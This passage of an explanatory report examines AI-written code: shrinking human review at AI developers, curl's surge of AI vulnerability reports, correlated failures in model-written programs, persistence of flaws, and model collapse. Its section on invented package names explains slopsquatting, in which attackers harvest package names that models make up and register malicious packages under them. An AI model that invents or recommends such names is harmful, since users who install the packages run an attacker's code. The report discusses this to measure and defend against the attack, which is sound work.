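GitHub's 40% is the more useful of the two October figures because it comes with a unit, a count and a statement of what it leaves out. Readers can work out the total and see that some agent work is missing. To make the 90% equally useful, Anthropic would have to publish the number of lines or commits behind it and explain how it treats generated files, pasted code and lines that people edit after Claude writes them. Anthropic could publish this information without releasing any of the code.

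## Human code review at organisations that build AI

Companies that report high shares of AI-written code have said much less about how closely their staff review it. The most obvious purpose of review is to catch defects. Someone reviewing the time-zone fix might notice that it gives wrong answers for dates before the country last changed its clocks. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, because a reviewer who understands a change can help repair it later. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. Review also establishes who is responsible, because a named person has approved the code.

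In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI companies should have to show auditors that their staff understand what they build. They cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the code change, and participation in review predicted the number of defects found after release. They also studied how much review AI developers' public code receives.

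### Review rates at 224 organisations

Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from the public GitHub repositories of 224 organisations. They included all 1,278 repositories of 179 AI developers and 857 AI-related repositories of 45 larger organisations such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the agents they searched for existed, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

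By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted pull requests had a trace of AI use, such as a trailer or an agent's account. This is a minimum for these organisations, but the sample overrepresents visible AI use because the researchers dropped organisations that showed almost none.

The study tracked the output of 337 regular contributors, who had submitted at least five pull requests in every quarter and averaged at least ten. Their median output rose from 6,260 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. It rose by 202% among those with detected AI use and by 132% among the rest, some of whom probably used AI undetected. The line counts also include generated files, and people who stay active for over two years may take on bigger jobs with or without AI.

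AI companies keep most of the code behind their own models private, so the study can't show how they review it, but it does quote some insiders. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic had reached a stage where, in the paper's summary, people manage agents "by exception only". These remarks suggest that human review of private code is declining, but they don't measure the decline.

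In the public repositories, the researchers counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. The June 2026 figures depend on the averaging method.

| Repositories and weighting | No detected AI | Detected AI |
|---|---|---|
| All, each pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| All, weighted by number of core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |
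| 332 active throughout, each pull request counts equally | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| 332 active throughout, weighted by core contributors | 83.1% | 82.0% |

When each pull request counts equally, those with detected AI were less likely to be reviewed than those without, by a median of about 8 percentage points over the nine months. The gap is about the same in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter. In the full sample, it disappears when the results are weighted by contributors. In the 332 repositories, the weighted gap was between 3 and 9 points until February 2026 and has since been close to zero.

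A gap in review rates that depends on the weighting may come from differences between projects. Suppose one project reviews 80% of its pull requests and another reviews 50%, and neither treats AI work differently. The first merges 900 human pull requests and 100 AI ones, and the second merges 100 of each. Together they review 77% of the human pull requests but only 65% of the AI ones, because a larger share of the AI work went to the project that reviews less. The study's results fit this explanation better than the idea that projects everywhere review AI code less often than human code.

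The figures above leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The researchers defined the group by volume alone, so it is unclear how much of the group's work came from AI. Its share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

These few accounts explain nearly all of the overall decline in review. Across all groups, the share of merged pull requests that a second person reviewed fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it fell from 78% to 77%. In the 332 continuously active repositories, the share rose slightly, from 77% to 78%, even with the high-volume accounts included. Established projects have therefore kept up their formal reviews, and the decline comes mostly from high-volume accounts in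 projects that entered the data later.

### Fewer comments and less time per line

A formal review may be no more than a click on "approve", so Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines. In pull requests without detected AI, the rate fell from 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. In those with detected AI, the June 2026 rate was 1.44, or 36% of the early 2024 rate. The decline also appears in the 332 continuously active repositories, where the June 2026 rate was 52% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests without detected AI and 36% for those with it.

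The rate could fall because reviewers comment less or because pull requests are longer. Readers can separate these two effects using the study's published totals.

| Reviewed pull requests | March 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines per pull request | 371 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.90 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

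Comments per line fell mainly because pull requests became much longer, though reviewers also left about a quarter fewer comments on each one. Pull requests with detected AI received the same number of comments as those without, and their rate per line is lower only because they are longer.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Most pull requests get none, and a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, just like one who didn't read the code. The count also excludes comments by AI reviewers, which may have raised some problems before a person could.

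Reviewers' time is harder to observe, but an example shows how growth in code could strain it. Suppose a reviewer spends five hours a week on 1,000 changed lines, or 18 seconds per line. If her colleagues' output grows to 2.83 times its earlier level, as the median contributor's did, the same five hours would allow 6.4 seconds per line, about 35% of the original time. Keeping to 18 seconds would take just over 14 hours a week. The study's confidence interval for the growth in code runs from 2.10 to 3.64 times, which would leave between 48% and 27% of the original time per line.

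The number of hours spent on review may have changed. Outside the high-volume accounts, reviewers left around 36,600 comments in June 2026, compared with 19,600 in March 2024, partly because the later data cover more projects and people. Over the same period, the reviewed code grew from about 5 million changed lines to 21 million. Reviewers seem to have done more work, but the amount of code grew much faster. Lines also differ in how much review time they need. A reviewer can approve a variable renamed in 50 places at a glance, while a ten-line change to a password check may need an hour.

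### What happened to curl

Unlike companies, most open-source projects can't hire more reviewers when they run short. The experience of one such project, curl, shows what happens when AI greatly increases the amount of material that maintainers have to check. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks it may have 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. His blog and weekly emails record how the project has dealt with AI-written security reports. Judging such a report isn't code review, but it takes up the same people's time, because they have to test the claim and then write or check a fix.

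In September 2025, a team of seven handled the three or four security reports that curl received each week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The project paid a reward, or bug bounty, for real vulnerabilities, and some people used language models to invent them. Stenberg estimated that three or four team members each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. At that rate, the team spent between 4.5 and 48 person-hours a week on reports, most of which identified no real vulnerability.

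LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop the fabricated reports. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming only partly worked. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the site where it received reports, but returned in March without the rewards. Stenberg explains the return in *curl security moves again* (2026).

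By April the fabricated reports had almost stopped, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost all of them involved AI, and 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI reports began. Ending curl's bounty may have discouraged people from inventing flaws, but it can't explain the same trend that developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and Python, described to Stenberg. Better models are probably the main reason.

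The accurate reports were harder to deal with than the fakes. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects calls to disregard anything from an AI. He argues that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. He writes in *Tag Archives*, a page of his posts about AI, that in the spring he was spending almost all his working days on the reports and that his wife had become worried about his hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July, as he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

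The break didn't last, and in mid-October about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. Even at the low end of his old estimate, handling them would take 15 hours of work a day. On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could help. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

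In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had therefore found 41 real problems, but it labelled eight times as many of them vulnerabilities as the maintainers did. Some of the difference arose because the project had recently become stricter about what it counted as a minor vulnerability. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the problems remained unfixed, and nobody had analysed another 23 ordinary bugs sent with it. The scanner's next 25 findings were waiting until after a release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 5 December 2026.

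Most of the flaws in this backlog are minor, and many involve combinations of settings that no real user is likely to try, but the maintainers have to investigate a flaw to know that it is harmless. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote a more extreme example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the findings would take 1,780 hours, not including any fixes. The company priced that time at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

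The surge in reports may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, wrote in a comment on Stenberg's April post that AI was clearing a long backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and that reports might fall once the backlog was gone. Stenberg also expects reports to slow eventually, but developers add new flaws whenever they change the code, and the scanners keep improving. In the week to 21 November, curl received only eight reports, none of them a vulnerability, but one week is too short to show a lasting decline.

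### A model in which AI starves open source

Economists have described how AI may also threaten maintainers by cutting off the attention that earns them money. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, study "vibe coding", in which people build software by telling an agent what they want and write little or no code themselves. A programmer who uses the time-zone library directly reads its documentation, and may report a bug or notice that its author offers paid support. When an agent installs the library, the user may never learn its name.

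In the model, developers pay to create a package before they know how good it will be. They can then release it, at a fixed cost for documentation and maintenance, and earn a reward for each user. That reward may be money, reputation or a better job. Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through an AI.

In the model, AI makes existing packages easier to use, which also makes new ones cheaper to build. But only direct users reward the developer, so if *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, the average reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) times its old value. The number of released packages is proportional to the average reward divided by the cost of release, so it falls by the same factor.

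The paper illustrates the model with a case where 70% of use goes through AI. In the model, with the paper's preferred settings, developers then release 70% fewer packages, average quality falls by 5%, and users end up 36% worse off despite the better tools. If only developers adopt AI and users still deal with packages directly, the harm disappears and developers start about 16% more projects.

Lower development costs can't make up for the lost reward. At 70% AI use, building a package becomes about 12% cheaper, so the average reward can fall by only 11% before developers start fewer projects. To stay within that limit, people who use a package through AI would have to bring its developer at least 84% as much reward as direct users do. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians.

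The mathematics is sound given the assumptions, so the important question is whether maintainers depend on direct users. The paper's best example is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using Tailwind. This supports the direction of the effect, but if revenue were proportional to direct attention, as the model assumes, a 40% fall in visits should have cut revenue by about 40%. Something else probably hurt sales too, or the lost visitors were unusually likely to buy.

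curl earns its money differently. Companies pay for support contracts because their products contain it, and they need it to be secure whether or not anyone reads the documentation. In the model, a project could survive without any income from AI users if at least 84% of its income didn't depend on how people used it. Koren and colleagues think that many projects fall well short of this. Their evidence is that large enterprises made up 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022, which says little about how a typical maintainer earns a living. They acknowledge that the model treats infrastructure and visible applications alike, though AI may affect them differently.

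The paper's evidence on how fast people switch to AI is also indirect. It cites the estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI wrote 29% of new American Python functions, and Anthropic's statements about its own code. Those figures measure who writes code, not how many users have stopped dealing with a package directly, and the 70% is only an illustration.

Finally, the model assumes that AI reduces contact between users and maintainers, but at curl contact has increased. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 21 November 2026, the project had already merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and many of them had help from AI. But much of the new contact takes up maintainers' time without earning them anything. The model could count this as part of the fixed cost of releasing and maintaining a package, but it assumes that AI leaves that cost unchanged. Doubling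 the cost would halve the number of released packages, just as halving the reward would. The paper may therefore overstate the harm to projects like curl from losing users' attention and miss the harm from the extra work that contact creates.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI can do some of the reviewing if it writes more code than people can check. The curl project runs AI review tools, including GitHub's Copilot, on its pull requests alongside human reviewers. When people find no more problems in a complicated change, the tools often find another one or two, which curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg says are worth fixing more often than not. He does not think the tools are good enough to replace people, who catch different mistakes and keep changes consistent with the project's design. This is his judgement as an experienced maintainer and is not based on a count of what each kind of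 reviewer missed.

AI scans of existing code have also been useful, and several of them led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. The security firm Aisle has found 35 published vulnerabilities with its AI tools, more than any other group or individual, and its employees have written several dozen commits, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). In September the firm reported 160 ordinary bugs, many with patches, which the project could work through in its own time, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 25 September 2026. Reporters who understand the code and help to fix it add to a project's capacity, while those who only forward an AI's findings take up its maintainers' time.

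A single scan can miss many vulnerabilities. In May 2026, curl received a report from a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. The maintainers accepted one of the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. By late August, the project had prepared fixes for 21 vulnerabilities in version 8.20, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 23 August 2026. That version came out about a week before the Mythos report, so most of the 21 were probably in the code that Mythos scanned. People using other tools found many flaws that Mythos had missed or had not reported. Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl, and Stenberg gave this as his reason for joining OSS-Scanner in his *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026.

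AI-written fixes need review as well. Some of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. The finding that Stenberg called completely wrong had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who applied its suggested change without review would have introduced the vulnerability it described into curl.

Automated tests can save reviewers time. AI-generated bug reports now often include a small program that triggers the fault. This program makes the report much quicker to check and can become a permanent test. But a test checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify, so it can't show that a feature is unnecessary or that a change will make later ones harder.

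Smaller changes would make each review easier, though they wouldn't reduce the total amount of code. Pull requests have been getting longer at the AI developers that Bodkin and colleagues studied. Limiting how much each person can submit at once does more to protect reviewers. In October, after a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their agents had made.

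A tool that detected defects perfectly would still do only part of a reviewer's job, because it would not give anyone the knowledge to maintain the code and could not take responsibility for accepting it. Stenberg says that knowing most of curl helps him make decisions and find faults, and people still approve every change to it. He now spends more time on review, partly because AI has given more people the confidence to contribute. Of the 14 people who had at least ten commits merged by late November, five were new that year. If they stay, curl will have more people who can review changes.

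## The same insecure code in unrelated projects

A reviewer looks at one project at a time, so even a careful one can't see when an AI has made the same mistake in hundreds of others. The abstract of *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly identical pieces of insecure code appear in unrelated projects, and suggests that these projects share a model rather than a maintainer.

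### How the study labelled code

Wang and colleagues ran a detector for AI-written code on two collections. The first holds the files changed by every commit from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. The second holds more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and pairs each piece of vulnerable code with its repair. The researchers labelled the vulnerable code and the repair separately to tell whether AI had introduced the flaw, fixed it, both or neither.

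Their detector combines five older ones, most of them built for prose. A file counts as AI-written if the most precise of the five reports over 90% confidence that it is. Otherwise, the detector averages all five scores, giving the most precise detector's score double weight, and compares the result with a cut-off of 0.53. The researchers tested it on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and the same number of files they generated with 11 language models.

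The detector attributed fewer than a quarter of all the vulnerabilities to AI, but it attributed 50.7% of those in which a program exports a spreadsheet where text from a stranger can run as a formula (CWE-1236 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses). It also attributed to AI 43.1% of those in which a program scrambles passwords with a method that is too quick to compute (CWE-916), which lets a thief who steals the scrambled versions try billions of guesses. The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as people's, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 against 7.1, but attackers could reach a larger share of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

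None of this shows that the same code recurs, since many programs can scramble passwords badly in different ways. The claim about nearly identical code appears only in the paper's abstract. The body doesn't define "near-identical", count the repeated pieces of code or list any projects that share one.

### Whether the detector could produce the result

The detector is also weak. On a test with equal numbers of AI and human files, it caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written. This means it also wrongly flagged about 29% of the human files.

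A detector with that error rate would report 29% AI code in a project that had none. The study's detector flagged fewer than 25% of the vulnerabilities as AI-written, which the correction formula used by Daniotti and colleagues would convert to a negative share. The study also puts AI's contribution in 2022 at 60–68%, although ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and Daniotti and colleagues estimated about 5% for American Python code. The study's percentages therefore can't be accurate shares of AI code. The human files in the test were more than a decade older than the code in the study, so the true error rates are unknown.

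The differences between weakness types might still be real. If the detector made mistakes equally often on every kind of code, its errors would shrink the differences between types instead of creating them. Correcting for the measured error rates leaves the 50.7% at about 51% and lowers the 43.1% to 33%, both far above the average.

But the detector probably makes mistakes more often on some kinds of code than on others. Code that exports a spreadsheet or scrambles a password tends to be short and conventional, and some detectors are more likely to label predictable text as machine-written. If the detector wrongly flags half of all human-written export functions, people could have written all the CWE-1236 flaws. Wang and colleagues did not measure the error rate for each kind of code.

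Chance could also partly explain the highest AI shares. If the list contained 100 weakness types with 20 cases each, and the detector flagged a quarter of the cases at random, one or two types would still show an AI share of 50% or more. The paper's text doesn't give the number of cases behind its two highest figures.

The detector has a worse problem with repeated code, because it gives identical code identical labels. If 50 programmers copied an insecure function from a tutorial, and the function happened to look machine-made, the detector would attribute all 50 copies to AI. It would then look as if a model had spread the flaw through unrelated projects. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the function became more common as people adopted AI, and that models write it when prompted. They could also avoid the detector by searching commits that agents have signed.

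### More flaws and shared flaws

Most studies of AI code count its flaws. The same flaw appearing in unrelated projects is a separate problem, and it can get worse even while the number of flaws falls.

Suppose an airline runs two time-zone programs from different suppliers and compares their answers. Each program fails on a given input with probability *p*. The correlation between their failures, *r*, is 0 if a failure in one has no bearing on the other, and 1 if they always fail together. For two events with the same probability, the correlation is

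*r* = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging gives the chance that both programs fail:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| Each program fails (*p*) | Correlation (*r*) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2.5% | 0.6 | 1.5% |

With *p* at 5%, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 makes a joint failure about 12 times as likely, even though neither program is less reliable. In the last row, each program fails half as often as in the first, but the two fail together six times as often. An airline that replaced two mediocre but independent programs with two better ones from the same model could therefore make a joint failure more likely.

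The effect is larger across many programs. If 100 programs each fail on 5% of inputs, an average of five fail per input, however correlated their failures are. When failures are independent, more than ten rarely fail at once. At a correlation of 0.6, on most inputs hardly any programs fail, but on a few inputs dozens do. The same arithmetic applies if *p* is the chance that a program contains a particular security hole. An attacker who works out how to exploit the hole in one program can then use the same method on many others.

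### Programs written separately that fail together

Human errors are correlated too. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote, which works best if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities work independently from one specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers interpreting ambiguous passages the same way, choosing similar designs and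 reasoning alike.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on the million random inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

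The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Switching to a different agent helped only a little, as 55% of pairs from different agents failed identically, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. For pairs in different programming languages, the published ranges imply an average correlation of roughly 0.6, the value used in the table above.

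One mistake in geometry caused most of this. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side. Those versions therefore reported that some points didn't fit when they did.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each of the 17,296 possible sets of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a set of three, and 68% of the sets never failed. But the sets that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 inputs on which versions failed together in every language. Voting corrected mistakes that only one version in a set made, but not the common mistake when at least two versions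 shared it.

The experiment covers a single program with difficult geometry, and its specification is ambiguous in places. It doesn't show that agents' mistakes are more alike than those of Knight and Leveson's programmers, some of whom also made geometry errors. AI could still make the problem worse through scale, because programmers who learned from different teachers and work in different companies can now all get their code from one model.

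### Why nobody can fix every copy at once

Shared flaws are much older than AI. A security flaw in a popular library affects every program that uses the flawed code. But a library has a name, version numbers and a maintainer. The maintainer repairs the code once and publishes a new version, a CVE entry lists the affected versions, and tools such as Dependabot open pull requests to update the projects that use the library.

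Suppose an agent writes the same weak password function directly into 1,000 projects. Each project then has its own copy, perhaps with different variable names. If one maintainer notices and repairs the function, the maintainers of the other 999 projects aren't notified, and no list exists of projects to warn. The AI company can train the model to stop writing the function, but the existing copies remain and may enter the training data of later models. A record of which model wrote which commit, such as the Linux kernel's original trailer, would at least narrow the search for copies.

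### Package names that models invent

The best evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes comes from the package names they make up. A model that writes a program may also tell the user to install a package to go with it, and sometimes no package with that name exists. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the names they invent. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that the attacker then doesn't have to guess which names people will type. The attacker registers a package containing malicious code under one of the names at PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When a model later suggests the name to someone else and that person installs the package, their computer runs the attacker's code.

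Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models referred to software packages that don't exist in a 2024 study. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these were each produced by only one model.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package references used invented names, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was no longer worse than the others.

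The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, and all five invented the same 104. These 104 make up less than 5% of the names, but the published totals imply that they account for 42% of the times a model suggested an invented package. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach the users of several AI companies. Churilov suggests that the models invent the same names because they learned from the same tutorials, many of which call a package by an informal name, and because they apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them.

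Attackers have been slow to take advantage. Within roughly six months, someone had registered about 1% of the names (25 of 2,282), and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, with no visible effect, although the sample could have revealed only a large effect. The registries had removed malware from at least 23 other names that the models suggested.

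These rates are easy to overstate. Python code that uses the scikit-image package imports it as "skimage", so a researcher who treats every import as a package name will count "skimage" as an invented package. Such mistakes and outdated package lists inflated the rates in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that people run on their own computers and flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented, but half of the 179 existed.

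Very small models often generate names of packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 39% of the package names from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters were invented. The rate was 16 to 21 percentage points lower for larger models in the same families.

Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages. If an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can choose another, so the invented name may do no harm. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

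Invented package names are easier to deal with than copied code because every installation goes through a registry, where blocking a name once protects the users of every model. PyPI already bans some names, and npm can hold a name so that nobody else can use it.

### Whether AI code has more flaws

Shared flaws would matter less if AI-written code had far fewer flaws than human code. Khosravani and Mockus compared commits by AI agents with human commits in the same projects and found some encouraging signs.

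| Agent | Agent commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted | Agent commits just before a human bug fix, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

Developers reverted, or undid, commits by Claude Code and Aider less often than human commits, and commits by OpenHands more often. For the last column, the researchers found each commit in which a person fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, a ratio of 0.33 means it made the previous change before about 10% of those fixes.

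The last column is the researchers' weakest evidence, because the real previous change may be among the commits missing from the archive. The method also counts only bugs that people fixed, so it misses an agent's mistakes when developers tell the agent to repair them. This could matter a great deal, since 55% of Claude Code's commits mention a bug fix, compared with 42% of human ones. Agents' commits are also newer, so there has been less time to find the bugs in them.

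The researchers checked the method on 357 cases against a more exact one that traces individual lines. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether AI or a person had made the earlier change. But the line-tracing method attributed only 1.1% of the changes to AI, so labeling every change as human would have matched it almost as often.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human code more carefully in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and extracted the functions and files that the comments described. They matched each one with human code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. A program that scans code for likely faults raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human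 code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The difference in total alerts varied by language, and in C the AI code had more.

The sample contains only AI code that somebody chose to keep and label, so it may be better than average. But Schreiber and Tippe got a similar result in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025). They scanned 7,703 labelled files from early 2024 and found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of them.

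These studies don't suggest that AI code is much more dangerous per line than human code. But they all estimate *p*, the chance of a flaw, and none measures *r*. Mao and colleagues come closest. They counted duplicated code and found less of it in AI code (14% of lines, against 28% for human code). However, they looked for copied text in their sample, and two programs can have the same flaw even if they have no lines in common.

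### Which flaws persist

A flaw does more harm the longer it stays in the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked flaws in 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five AI assistants. They ran automatic checkers on each file before and after the commit, and attributed an issue to the AI if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each of these issues was still in the project's latest version.

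About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Most (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 6.0% were errors that could stop a program, and 4.7% were security risks. The assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security risks as they removed.

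Of the issues that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the code. That included 21.3% of issues less than three months old and 22.8% of those more than nine months old. Developers seem to remove most issues early or not at all, although the two groups come from different periods and may differ in other ways. One commit from December 2024 made a program wait for a web server with no time limit, and the code has stayed that way. In another project, a reference to a variable that didn't exist lasted 42 days, even though it crashed the program whenever that part ran.

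Liu and colleagues give survival rates by age but not by type, so it is unclear whether security risks last longer than unused variables. They also don't compare the results with human code, because they could not be sure that unmarked commits were free of AI. In a sample they checked by hand, 86% of the issues the checkers reported were real, and in 85% of cases the tracing was right about whether an issue had survived.

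Mao and colleagues did compare AI code with human code, but they followed files instead of individual flaws. Developers changed the AI code more over the next 30 and 90 days, and took longer to stop changing it. This might mean that problems in AI code are found late. But the researchers deliberately took the human code from periods when the project was stable, and code from such periods should need fewer changes whoever wrote it.

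All five assistants in Liu's study produced a similar mix of problems, with code smells far more common than errors or security risks. These categories are too broad to show whether the assistants share the same flaws. Mao and colleagues found that unused code caused the most alerts in both AI and human work.

### Scanning for a repeated flaw

Repetition may also make a model's flaws easier to find than a person's, which are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues argue that models produce a narrow set of insecure patterns, which researchers could catalogue for each model and use to design checking tools and programming languages.

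Liu's figures give this some support. One rule, which looks for file paths that an outsider might manipulate, produced 38% of the security warnings, and adding a rule about unsafe text formatting brings the share to 59%. A company that scanned for just these two patterns would get most of the warnings that a full set of security rules would produce. Many of those warnings would be about harmless code, however, because such rules detect risky forms of code but don't check whether an attacker can reach them.

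Scanning works less well for mistakes with no recognisable form. The faulty circle calculation in the missile program is a correct formula for a different problem, so no general rule would flag it. Ron and colleagues found the mistake by comparing each program's answers with those of a trusted version, which most projects don't have.

Attackers can scan public code too, without having to repair the flaws they find. Maintainers' repairs can fall far behind discoveries, as curl's backlog shows. If many projects share a recognisable flaw, an agent could send each of them the same fix, but every maintainer would still have to review it, merge it and release a new version.

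## Training models on code that models wrote

AI companies train new models on public code, and a growing share of that code comes from earlier models. The best-known warning about this comes from an experiment on ordinary text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. The later models predicted real text less well and produced some nonsense. The researchers call this gradual loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse".

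The experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the real articles. They then gave it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and it wrote a continuation for each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it write another, and so on for nine generations.

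The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, performance declined only slightly.

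Three kinds of error build up from one generation of models to the next. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fit it imperfectly, but the main error comes from sampling. If a dataset of a million items contains something once, a new sample of a million has about a 37% chance of missing it, and no later generation can recover it from that sample. Rare material therefore disappears first, which in code might include the handling of time zones that are 45 minutes off the hour. If the process continues, the output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

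### Why variety shrinks

The simplest case replaces the language model with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². Each generation draws *M* numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the sample average *x̄*, and the new variance *v* is the average squared distance from it:

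*v* = (1/*M*) × Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so *v* tends to be too small. Rewriting it in terms of the true mean shows by how much:

*v* = (1/*M*) × Σ(*xᵢ* − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

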